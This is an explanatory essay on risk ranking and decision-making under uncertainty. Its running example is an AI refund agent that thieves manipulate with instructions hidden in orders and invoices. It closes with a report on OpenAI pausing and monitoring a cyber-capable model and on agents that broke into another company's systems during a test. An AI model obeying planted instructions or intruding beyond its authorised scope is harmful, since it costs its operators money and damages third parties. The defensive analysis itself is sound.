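Here λ is the part's failure rate, *t* is its operating time, α is the share of the part's failures that take this form, and β is the chance that such a failure causes a loss of a given severity. Severity is a label, from category I (the worst) to category IV (minor), rather than a factor in the product, and the engineer adds up criticality numbers only within one category.

In the standard's example, a part has a base failure rate of 0.10 per million hours. Multiplying by correction factors for the part's use, surroundings and quality (1.5 × 40 × 1.2) raises this to 7.2. The mission lasts one hour, and β is 0.5.

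| Failure mode | Category | α | Criticality number, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | II | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 × 1 = 1.08 |
| Second | II | 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 × 1 = 0.72 |
| Third | IV | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 7.2 × 1 = 1.80 |

The part's criticality number in category II is 1.08 + 0.72, or 1.80. The third mode also comes to 1.80 with the same β, but its losses are minor, so the engineer keeps the two figures separate.

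For the refund agent, the failure rate per conversation and the number of conversations can replace λ and *t*. The agent makes 20 wrong requests in 10,000 conversations a day. If planted orders cause 5% of these requests, and 90% of those lead to a loss above $500, the criticality number is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.002 × 10,000, or 0.9 such losses a day. The criticality number combines the failure rate and the chance of harm from the three-factor identity, but leaves out the average loss.

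Because severity is only a label, nobody has to decide how many minor losses are as bad as one catastrophe. But the numbers don't determine whether 0.01 in category I should rank above 1.80 in category II. Some organisations settle this with rules based on severity alone.

The numbers are also less exact than they look, because β is the analyst's judgement and the standard's guideline for a "probable loss" runs from 0.1 to 1. Within that range, the total of 1.80 in the example could be anything from 0.36 to 3.6. The standard therefore restricts criticality numbers to use as "indicators of relative priorities".

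Engineers who don't have failure rates can sort the modes into five levels of likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". The standard's suggested cut-offs for these levels are shares of the part's overall probability of failure. A mode that accounts for a quarter of a part's failures is therefore "frequent" even if the part fails only once a century. The levels are useful for comparing the modes of one part but can be misleading across different parts.

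### The risk priority number

Ford brought FMEA to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*. Car makers have traditionally ranked failure modes by a risk priority number (RPN), which is the product of three scores from 1 to 10:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means the failure is hard to detect. The formula looks like the three-factor identity, but it multiplies scores instead of probabilities and dollars.

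Selvan, Jegadheesan and colleagues (2013), in *Failure Effects and Resolution of Modes*, print a traditional set of scales, which gives two very different failures the same RPN:

| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failure | 10 (hazardous, without warning) | 2 (1 in 150,000) | 3 (16–25% of defects reach the customer) | 60 |
| Annoying failure | 3 (slight annoyance) | 5 (1 in 400) | 4 (26–35% of defects reach the customer) | 60 |

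Ties like this are common. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) point out in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers* that 24 combinations of scores give 60. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. None of them fall between 900 and 1,000, and 67 are no higher than 200.

In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), Bowles calls the method easy to apply but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". He objects to the gaps and ties, and also to treating rankings as quantities. The scores are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not a distance, like places in a race. The winner may finish one second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish an hour ahead of third place, so multiplying their places makes no sense.

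The choice of labels can therefore decide the ranking, even though it doesn't change how the product fails. If slight annoyance were a 4 on the severity scale instead of a 3, the annoying failure would have an RPN of 80 and rank above the dangerous one. If instead "1 in 150,000" were rated 3, the dangerous failure would have an RPN of 90 and rank first.

The occurrence scale causes a larger error. Going from 3 to 6 doubles the RPN, but on Selvan and colleagues' scale the frequency rises from 1 in 15,000 to 1 in 80, which is about 188 times as often. Suppose the refund agent has two failure modes with these frequencies, and each has a detection score of 5:

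| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Loss per 15,000 conversations, before any checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a planted order for $900 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 | $900 |
| Refunds $40 twice | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 | $7,500 |

The two failure modes have equal RPNs, but if checks catch the same share of each, the double refunds cost the shop more than eight times as much.

The effect of a small change in one score also depends on the other two. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN if occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 if they are both 1.

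Adding the scores would make more sense if the scales were logarithmic, with each step multiplying the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. The 2018 edition of the IEC's FMEA standard includes this sum as an alternative, according to Ciani and colleagues. The sum separates the failures that tied at 60, giving the dangerous one 15 and the annoying one 12. But it can take only 28 values, from 3 to 30, so it produces even more ties, with up to 75 combinations sharing one total. The traditional scales also aren't logarithmic. The step from 3 to 4 in occurrence multiplies the frequency by 7.5, while the step from 8 to 9 multiplies it by less than 3.

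### Action priority and the case for simple scores

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with an "action priority" of high, medium or low. An engineer looks up the three scores in a table that gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection. Barsalou gives these examples:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
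|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | High |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 40 | Low |

The rating is a priority for action, not a level of risk. If the priority is high, the team must act or explain in writing why existing measures are enough. If it is medium, the team should do the same, and if it is low, the team may do neither.

The table prevents a hard-to-detect nuisance from ranking as high as a threat to life. It doesn't correct the error in the refund example, where the RPN gave too little weight to frequency, and its emphasis on severity could make that error worse. A car maker may have good reason to prevent injuries before a larger number of minor defects. The shop has only money at stake in both failure modes, so it would do better to estimate the losses directly.

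Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to see whether the new method would save work. Teams that acted on every high and medium priority would take about as many actions as teams that acted on every RPN of 100 or more, but they would take fewer if they acted only on high priorities. Real worksheets may contain a different mix of scores, so the savings in a factory could differ.

The RPN still has a practical case in its favor. Ciani and colleagues compared several replacements and found that each removed some flaws and introduced others. For example, exponential formulas produce fewer ties, but the numbers are so large that the results are hard to interpret. They concluded that the classical RPN is still suitable in many practical cases, depending on how much analysis a company has the resources to do. A team that knows its product and uses the same scales throughout may need only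 a rough order for next week's work.

This defence answers well the complaint that an RPN of 200 isn't twice the risk of an RPN of 100, because the team never needs it to be. It is weaker against ties and reversals, which occur within a single team's list, though the team can catch many of them by looking at the three separate scores before it decides. The defence fails when a customer requires every supplier to reduce any RPN above some threshold, a practice that Barsalou advises against. Scores from different suppliers then have to mean the same thing, and a supplier can meet the requirement by giving lower scores.

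### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or a rating, such as green for low risk and red for high. The most common size is five by five, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), though some companies use three by three and others eight by eight.

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the shop rates failure modes that happen up to once a day and cost up to $1,000 each time:

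| | Loss under $500 | Loss of $500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 times a day | Medium | High |
| Less than 0.5 times a day | Low | Medium |

Planted orders cost the shop $600 each and succeed 0.15 times a day, so the matrix rates them as medium. Repeated payments cost $400 each and happen 0.35 times a day, so it rates them as low. A shop that followed the matrix would fix planted orders first, even though they cost an average of $90 a day and repeated payments cost $140.

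This case follows a construction that Louis Anthony Cox published in 2008 and that *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes. In it, frequency falls as severity rises. For both of the shop's failure modes, the daily frequency and the loss in thousands of dollars add up to 0.75. For every combination with that sum, a low rating means an expected loss above $125 a day and a medium rating means one below $125. The matrix therefore always puts a low and a medium risk from this set in the wrong order, while a coin toss would order them correctly half the time.

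Frequency and severity are often negatively related, because organisations have usually worked hardest to make their worst accidents rare. The matrix would do better if they were unrelated, though it could still misrank some pairs of risks.

A finer grid doesn't remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on Cox's proof, explains why. A line through all the points with the same expected loss curves downward, because a more severe failure has to be rarer to keep the expected loss the same. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts through cells, and some points in the higher-rated of two neighbouring cells have a smaller expected loss than some points in the lower-rated one.

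Cox's minimum requirement for a reliable matrix was that every point in a red cell should be a greater risk than every point in a green cell. It follows that red and green cells can't share an edge, so the matrix needs at least three colours, and that no cell in the lowest row or column can be red. He added two requirements, roughly that a small increase in risk shouldn't jump straight from green to red, and that equal risks should have the same colour at the extremes. A three-by-three matrix with three colours can then have only one colouring. The five cells along the lowest row and column are green, the opposite corner is red, and the other three are yellow.

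Many people would object to that colouring because it makes a catastrophe in the lowest likelihood class green. The colouring depends on the assumption in Cox's proof that risk equals probability times severity. Someone who gives catastrophes more weight than this product does can reasonably choose other colours, but then has to say how much more.

Organisations don't always give that explanation. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix whose scores give likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence 0.6. A "highly likely" catastrophe gets 4.0, and an "almost certain" serious event gets 3.8. Wall could find no reason for the weights. He argues that colours and scores are meaningless unless they express the preferences of the person making the decision.

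Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme that used a risk matrix, replied to Cox in a comment on the blog post. He objected that probability and impact are both uncertain and shouldn't be multiplied as if they were single numbers. His programme's engineers defined the five levels of each axis in specific engineering terms, and a board gathered data on each risk before placing it in the matrix. The blog's author agreed that this approach was better, but replied that Cox's results apply wherever people define risk by a formula such as probability times impact.

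Vatanpour and colleagues tested the problem on real data, using twelve infections that people can catch from a blood transfusion. In Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996, the more severe infections were generally rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The matrix still put the observed risks in the right order. It misranked risks only when they added hypothetical infections from a curve they had fitted to the data. But its "low" category included some risks a thousand times as large as others. The researchers concluded that risk matrices should inform decisions rather than drive them, and that people shouldn't abandon the matrices wholesale.

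The test was fairly easy to pass because the researchers based each infection's severity value on the matrix's own severity categories, so the matrix and the figures they checked it against weren't independent. The test does show that a reversal that is possible in theory needn't occur in every set of data.

### Probability and consequence

The transfusion data also show how the product of frequency and severity can mislead. HIV had a frequency of one in a million donors and a severity value of 100,000, which gives a risk of 0.1. Epstein–Barr virus had a frequency of 0.9 and a severity value of 100, which gives a risk of 90, or 900 times that of HIV. A hospital that knew only the two products could not tell that Epstein–Barr infection was common and fairly mild, while HIV infection was very rare and deadly.

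When there are several scenarios, multiplying each one's probability by its consequence and adding up the products gives the expected loss, which is only the average of the possible outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick therefore insist on "probability *and* consequence" instead of "probability times consequence", and propose drawing a risk curve to show the whole range of outcomes.

To draw one, an analyst lists the scenarios from the least to the most damaging and adds up their probabilities, starting from the bottom of the list. The table shows this for the largest incident in the refund agent's year, again with invented figures.

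| Largest incident of the year | Loss | Probability | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer claims refunds on fictitious orders | $1,000 | 50% | 75% |
| The agent pays a day's refunds twice | $10,000 | 20% | 25% |
| A gang sends planted orders all weekend | $100,000 | 4% | 5% |
| Attackers automate false claims for weeks | $1,000,000 | 1% | 1% |

The remaining 25% of years have no such incident. Plotting the last column against the loss gives a descending staircase. Each scenario stands for a range of similar ones, so Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth curve through the steps. One end of the curve shows the chance of any damage, and the other shows the greatest possible damage. A well-known US study of reactor safety used such curves to compare deaths from causes such as air crashes and dam failures.

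The expected loss is $500 + $2,000 + $4,000 + $10,000, or $16,500 a year. Yet in 95% of years the largest incident costs $10,000 or less, and more than half of the expected loss comes from a scenario that happens once a century on average. Another shop that lost exactly $16,500 every year would have the same expected loss but could budget for it, while the first shop has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million and perhaps closing.

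Expected loss is a better guide for someone who faces many independent risks of this kind. If a company owned 1,000 such shops, its annual losses would usually be within a few million dollars of $16.5 million, provided the incidents were unrelated. If all the shops ran the same agent, one attack could work on all of them in the same week, and the average would again be a poor guide to losses in a bad year.

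A single curve doesn't show uncertainty about the probabilities or separate different kinds of damage. If the shop is unsure whether the probability of the million-dollar attack is 1% or 5%, Kaplan and Garrick would draw a family of curves. For several kinds of damage, such as lost money and disclosed addresses, they use a surface or a table. One of their examples, for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation.

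Wall argues that a decision also depends on how much the decision maker minds each outcome. He illustrates this with a simulation of what earthquakes might cost over 20 years. A manager who counts any cost above 20 units as a loss would find the risk significant. The same manager would not if that threshold were above about 27.8 units, although the probabilities and costs are identical. Kaplan and Garrick leave preferences out on purpose, because they want to inform the public about a risk and let it decide what to accept. This separation seems sensible for public risks, and it also lets people who disagree about what is acceptable use the same curve.

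### Adding up many failure modes

To decide whether the agent is safe enough to run, the shop needs the combined risk of all its failure modes. The probability that at least one of them occurs has a lower and an upper limit:

largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of all the probabilities

The probability that at least one failure mode occurs is no lower than the probability of the most likely mode, and equals it if the other modes occur only when that mode does. It is no higher than the sum of the modes' probabilities, or 100% if the sum exceeds that, and equals the sum if no two modes ever occur together. If the modes are independent, the formula that Jones and colleagues use for aggregate risk gives the exact probability, which is close to the sum when the sum is small.

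When failure modes tend to occur together, a month with no failures is more likely, but the bad months are worse. This differs from safeguards, where a tendency to fail together makes harm more likely. Expected losses add up whether or not the failure modes are related. If two modes each have a 10% chance of occurring in a month and each costs $100,000, the expected loss is $20,000 a month.

| | Independent | Always together |
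|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 19% | 10% |
| Chance of losing $200,000 | 1% | 10% |

Many small risks can together outweigh the one at the top of the list. Suppose the shop's highest-ranked failure mode has a 2% monthly chance of costing $10,000. Below it are 60 minor modes, each with a 1% monthly chance of costing $1,000.

| | Top-ranked mode | 60 minor modes together |
|---|---|---|
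| Chance of at least one failure a month | 2% | 1% to 60%; 45% if independent |
| Loss each time | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $200 | $600 |

Fixing the top-ranked mode would remove only a quarter of the expected loss. It may still be the right one to fix first, because that saves $200 a month, while fixing any one of the others saves $10. The ranking helps a shop choose its next repair, but a shop that fixed the top mode and then considered the agent safe would be ignoring most of its expected loss. A single remedy that worked on many of the minor modes, such as checking every claim against a delivery record, could save more than fixing the top one.

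The minor modes matter less if the shop mainly fears a large loss. They would have to cause ten failures in one month to cost $10,000, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion if the modes are independent. But a faulty update to the language model could cause all ten at once, so the shop should check whether the modes share a cause before relying on that figure.

Scores and colours can't show any of this, because they can't be meaningfully added. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard on this limitation of risk matrices, which says that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. RPNs have the same limitation. Suppose a failure mode occurs in 1 of 80 conversations and scores 6 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 3 for detection. Its RPN is 108, so a team with a threshold of 100 has to act. If the analyst splits it into five narrower modes that each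 occur in 1 of 400 conversations, the occurrence score falls to 5 and each RPN is 90. All five are now below the threshold, although the agent fails as often as before. Adding the five RPNs doesn't recover the original 108, because they total 450. Criticality numbers would add up to the original number, because the analyst would divide α among the five modes.

Even with accurate figures, working down a ranked list can lead to a poor choice of remedies. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this can happen when the remedies' benefits are uncertain and correlated. As with safeguards, a less reliable defence can be the better choice if it doesn't share the others' weaknesses. Suppose the shop can afford two of three defences against planted orders. Two are filters that each have a 60% chance of working, but succeed or fail together. The third has a 50% chance of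 working, independently of the filters. A manager who works down the list buys both filters, which gives the shop a 60% chance of being protected. Buying one filter and the third defence would raise that chance to 80%.

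## Deciding when the probability is unknown

Every method of ranking failure modes needs a likelihood, even if it is only a score from 1 to 10. Sometimes people know how a failure would happen and how much harm it would do, but have no good basis for judging how likely it is. Suppose the shop's owner wants the refund agent to pay suppliers as well as customers. The agent would read invoices that arrive by email and pay them from an account that holds $200,000. A thief could get the agent to send him the whole balance by hiding an instruction in an invoice. The $100 cap wouldn't work for these payments, because genuine invoices run to thousands of dollars. The owner has no record of such thefts, and tests with planted complaints about lamps are poor evidence of what a thief would try for $200,000.

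### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists distinguish decisions under risk, in which the probabilities of the outcomes are known, from decisions under uncertainty, in which they are unknown or only partly known. A bet on a fair die is the first kind, and the invoice plan is the second.

According to Hansson (2004) in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, almost all real decisions are decisions under uncertainty, because only textbook dice and coins have probabilities known for certain. Treating a decision as one under risk is therefore a choice to simplify it. That choice is reasonable when the probability comes from a component's long service record, as Hansson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but much less so when it comes from an expert's estimate of how often a new type of component will fail.

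How much doubt a person can reasonably ignore also depends on the stakes. In Hansson's example, a man checks a revolver, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. If a woman then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can reasonably say no, although he has learned nothing new about the revolver. Likewise, the shop's owner might assume that the agent reads invoices correctly when she plans next week's work, but not when she decides whether to give it access to $200,000.

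### What an interval does to a choice

A person with partial knowledge can give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this state of belief to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. The lowest and highest opinions are the ends of the range.

Suppose the owner can say only that the chance of a theft in the coming year is between 0.5% and 10%. A member of staff could approve every payment for $4,000 a year, and we assume this would prevent the theft. Approval is worth its cost if the probability of theft is above $4,000/$200,000, or 2%.

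| Probability of theft | Expected loss without approval | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 1% | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 2% | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 10% | $20,000 | $4,000 |

An owner whose single best guess was 1% would go without approval. With the interval, the choice is less clear, because approval costs more than the expected loss it avoids at one end and much less at the other. She needs a further rule to choose, and *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several. Under a cautious rule called Gamma-maximin, she compares the worst expected result of each option and pays the $4,000 to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. Under its optimistic counterpart, Gamma-maximax, she compares the best expected results and goes without approval.

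In other cases, every probability in the interval leads to the same decision. Suppose the bank offers, for $500 a year, to pay only accounts on a list that staff have checked, and this prevents the theft equally well. The list is worth buying at any probability above 0.25%. The owner's whole interval lies above that, so she should buy it without spending more time on the estimate.

Some rules only eliminate bad options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss two of them, maximality and E-admissibility, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Both exclude an option if some other option has a higher expected value for every probability in the set. Maximality excludes nothing else, so if the bank's list isn't available, the owner may either pay for approval or go without. E-admissibility also requires an option to be the best for at least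 one probability in the set.

The two rules differ on compromises. Suppose spot checks cost $3,000 a year and halve the chance of theft. E-admissibility excludes them because they are never the cheapest option. Having no safeguard is cheapest when the chance of theft is below 2%, and full approval is cheapest above that. Maximality permits spot checks because neither alternative is better across the whole interval. Spot checks beat full approval below 1% and beat having no safeguard above 3%.

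The philosopher Adam Elga objects that intervals permit foolish choices. In his example, a bookmaker offers two bets, one after the other, to someone who puts the probability of an event between 10% and 80%. The first pays her $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs her $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees her $5, yet maximality lets her refuse both. Someone with a single probability would always find at least one bet attractive. Chandler replies that Elga hasn't shown that only precise probabilities satisfy the principle behind his argument. He adds that at least one version of the interval approach, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker principle.

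### Choosing a number anyway

Kaplan and Garrick would have the owner settle on a probability. They think it is a misunderstanding to say there is too little data to use probability, because a degree of belief is meant for exactly that situation. To give the number a meaning, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If the owner expects a theft this year more strongly than she would expect to draw a coupon numbered 20 or lower, her probability is above 2% and she should pay for approval.

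Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, makes a practical case for the same approach. Verbal judgements such as "a small risk" don't let people compare risks consistently, and they usually neglect how failures depend on one another. Analysts without direct statistics can also look for evidence elsewhere. When engineers designed the first nuclear power plants, their best source of experience was US Navy submarine reactors. The shop could look up how often thieves deceive human clerks with false invoices, and test how often its agent obeys instructions planted in such invoices. Some experts "may not even know what they do not know", so Paté-Cornell would consult experts only on the parts of the problem they really know.

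The main objection is that a single number can't show how little evidence supports it. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this with an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Both make sense for someone who prefers known odds. Another explanation is that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage. That suspicion would be justified in the shop's case, because a thief chooses what to put in the invoice.

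Defenders of precise probabilities can reply that the owner has to decide either way, and that if she declines to pay $4,000 she is acting as if the probability were below 2%. But her choice doesn't prove that she believes this. If she thought the probability was exactly 2%, a $100 discount on the approval would be enough to make her pay. If she could only place it between 0.5% and 10%, she could still be undecided after the discount. The coupon question is useful to her even if she rejects precise probabilities, because she only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 2%. If she can't, choosing 1% or 3% would only hide her uncertainty.

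### The knowledge behind the number

In *A conceptual framework for risk assessment and risk management*, Aven (2010) accepts subjective probabilities but wants analysts to also report the knowledge and assumptions behind them. He imagines an analyst in the 1970s who estimates a 1% chance that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next 30 years. Nothing known at the time strongly suggested a higher figure, but the estimate alone did not show how poorly people understood the effects of diving, and many divers did become seriously ill.

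Aven's main example is a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger in Norway. The analysts assumed that if a passing ship hit a tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would catch fire at once, so they left out the possibility that a cloud of gas would drift towards the neighbours. According to Aven, they never explained how such cold, heavy gas would ignite, or tested how their results would change if it didn't. The operator concluded from the calculated probabilities that the risk was acceptable. When a contractor later repeated the assessment with full engineering details, the estimated frequency of accidents with at least 100 deaths was 56 times as high as in the first assessment.

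One might object that doubts about an assumption belong in the probability itself. Suppose the shop's estimate of 1% assumes that the bank will freeze any unusually large transfer. If there is a 10% chance that the bank won't, and the probability of theft would then be 30%, the overall figure is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

which is high enough to justify paying for approval. Aven agrees that analysts can adjust a probability in this way, but replies that they can't do it for every assumption. The ones that remain should appear next to the number, where somebody can challenge them.

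However, the shop owner can't decide what to do just from a note that the knowledge is weak. Aven accepts this because he thinks an assessment should inform a decision rather than determine it. His approach might help the owner most by prompting them to call the bank.

### Precaution and severity

Some people would ignore the probability and prevent any sufficiently terrible outcome. The best argument for this is that an average is a good guide only when good and bad luck can even out over many cases, and, as Hansson points out, nothing could make up for a nuclear war.

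A rule based only on severity can forbid every available choice, though. Suppose the rule forbids any choice that could conceivably lead to a vast harm, which for the shop means bankruptcy. Letting the agent pay invoices could bankrupt the shop if a thief empties the account. Keeping the agent away from invoices could also bankrupt it, if overworked staff pay a supplier late, the supplier stops deliveries before Christmas and the customers never return. The rule therefore forbids both choices. Kaplan and Garrick similarly answer the critic who distrusts any finite list of accidents by pointing out that the list of dangers is also incomplete for whatever people do instead of building nuclear reactors.

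Defenders of precaution avoid this result by requiring some evidence of danger. Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration and in European Union law, authorities may, and often should, take protective measures when it is scientifically reasonable to suspect a danger to health or the environment but the evidence is not conclusive. The theft would meet this standard if a tester had made the agent obey an order in an invoice. The story about the supplier would not meet it until someone had evidence that late payments threatened deliveries.

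Hansson gives a good reason not to wait for proof. As a rough rule, studies of human populations can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if the disease becomes at least about 10% more common. If 10% of people die of some disease anyway, a chemical could kill another one in 100 without any study detecting it. Yet the proposed limits for a negligible risk of death are commonly between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Requiring conclusive evidence before acting could therefore leave people exposed to risks a thousand times larger than those they regard as negligible.

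Hansson would lower the standard of proof for protective measures but keep scientists in charge of judging the evidence. Airlines already do something similar when they delay a flight because an engine might have a serious defect. It is harder to settle how much evidence should be enough, and Hansson admits that lowering the standard in one field creates problems in others. A toxicologist who takes weakly supported health risks seriously should, in principle, also reconsider weakly supported claims in the underlying biochemistry.

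The threshold also doesn't help when there is good evidence that either choice could cause vast harm. The decision maker then has to compare, at least roughly, how likely the harms are, and the severity rule was supposed to make that comparison unnecessary.

### Close possible worlds

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard distinguishes serious dangers from merely conceivable ones without using probability. On his modal account, an event is risky if it happens in "close possible worlds", meaning ways things could have gone that differ little from how they did go. The closer the nearest world in which the event happens, the greater the risk.

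Suppose one theft succeeds only if the thief correctly guesses a random seven-digit payment code. Another succeeds only if the bank's software fails, the clerk is ill and the backup clerk forgets her password, all on the same afternoon. Each has a probability of one in ten million. On the modal account, the guessed code may still be the greater risk, because only the thief's guess would have to change for that theft to succeed, while the other would require several changes. This fits the way people react to near misses, which feel dangerous even when harm was very unlikely.

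Hansson finds it far from clear how to define or measure the distance between possible worlds. Seven wrong digits could count as one small difference or as seven. The account also holds the relevant initial conditions fixed, so someone has to decide which conditions are relevant. If the clerk's good health is one of them, the second theft doesn't happen in any of the worlds considered. The owner can still usefully ask how little would have to change for the money to disappear. But two people who disagree about the answer have no agreed way to settle it, and they may fall back on judging which changes are more probable.

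### Removing the hazard

Engineers often avoid having to estimate a probability by removing the hazard, which is called inherent safety. If a factory replaces a flammable liquid with one that doesn't burn, nobody needs to estimate how often sparks occur. Fire extinguishers and spark guards leave the liquid in place, where an unforeseen chain of events could still ignite it. Similarly, the shop could let the agent read invoices and prepare payments without giving it access to the account. A hidden instruction could then produce a false entry in a list, but the agent couldn't send any money.

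Removing the hazard often removes the benefit too. The owner wanted the agent to pay invoices so that her staff wouldn't have to. A change made for safety can also create new dangers. Before car makers introduced airbags widely around 1990, engineers tested them with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still caused many injuries, mostly minor, until engineers studied real accidents and improved the design.

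The owner can instead remove part of the hazard. If she keeps $5,000 in the account the agent uses and tops it up each morning, a thief can take at most $5,000 a day. She can rely on this limit without knowing how often thieves will try, as long as the agent can't reach the other account.

### Fixed requirements in nuclear power and aviation

A limit like this is a fixed requirement, which a system has to meet however unlikely the danger is. Touzet and colleagues describe how regulators in nuclear power and aviation combine such requirements with probabilities. The designers of a nuclear plant must show that it can survive certain severe accidents, such as a break in a main cooling pipe, regardless of how probable they are. The fuel has to stay below a set temperature even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time.

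The nuclear industry also analyses thousands of possible accidents to estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged, how likely radioactive material would be to escape, and how it would affect people nearby. These analyses became more influential after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with the fixed tests.

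An aircraft has to be able to climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rare such a failure is. Manufacturers also estimate the likelihood and severity of many other hazards. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, doesn't accept probabilities as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Engineers there have still used probabilities to study fires in new lithium-ion batteries, for which they had no historical evidence.

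Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar mixture for advanced AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must" be zero, and that developers should have to prove that these harms can't happen. But the nuclear and aviation requirements don't achieve zero. For example, an aircraft that can climb on one engine can still lose both. A fixed requirement guarantees at most that the system will withstand the listed events under stated assumptions.

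Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that such a list is hard to write for AI. A general-purpose model can behave in too many ways, it may find a way around a rule, and developers can't directly test a catastrophe such as losing control of it. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, fixed requirements are more practical for the equipment around a model than for the model itself. An engineer can check that the agent's account never holds more than $5,000 without understanding how the agent reads invoices.

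### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In August 2026 OpenAI acted on a danger without stating its probability. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

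The announcement gives no probability that Astra had this capability, or that anyone would suffer harm if it did. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor the model in every application where it acted as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

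"Cannot rule out" is a very weak statement on its own, because almost nothing can be ruled out completely. But OpenAI based its conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, so it had evidence of more than a conceivable danger. That is closer to the reasonable suspicion that the precautionary principle requires. The suspicion was about a capability, though, which is a hazard rather than a harm. People would have been harmed only if the safeguards had also failed and either an attacker had misused the model or the model had acted without permission.

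OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the delays and extra computing that acting required. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI took these measures in response to suspicion about Astra and also to an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test.

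One of the new rules reverses the usual burden of proof. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes sense if a needless pause wastes a few hours of computing and a real breach could do lasting damage. It makes less sense if false alarms are so common that staff begin to dismiss them without checking them.

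On 1 September OpenAI announced that further tests had confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This alone doesn't prove that the August decision was right. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. If the bridge holds, she was lucky but still made a bad decision. By the same reasoning, pausing work on Astra could have been sensible even if the model had turned out harmless.

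OpenAI didn't follow a severity-only rule, because it prepared to release Astra after finding that the model was at the Critical level. It limited access to the most advanced cyber capabilities and argued that defenders need such models to find flaws before attackers do. It also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, again without giving a probability. Its evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards back up those refusals, but the test doesn't show how often they would stop the remaining 8.5%.

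## How AI developers and regulators use the distinction

OpenAI limited access to Astra because of what the model could do, and gave no probability that it would harm anyone. Other large AI developers also base such decisions mainly on what their models can do. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so some companies will have to estimate both.

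### The EU's definition of risk

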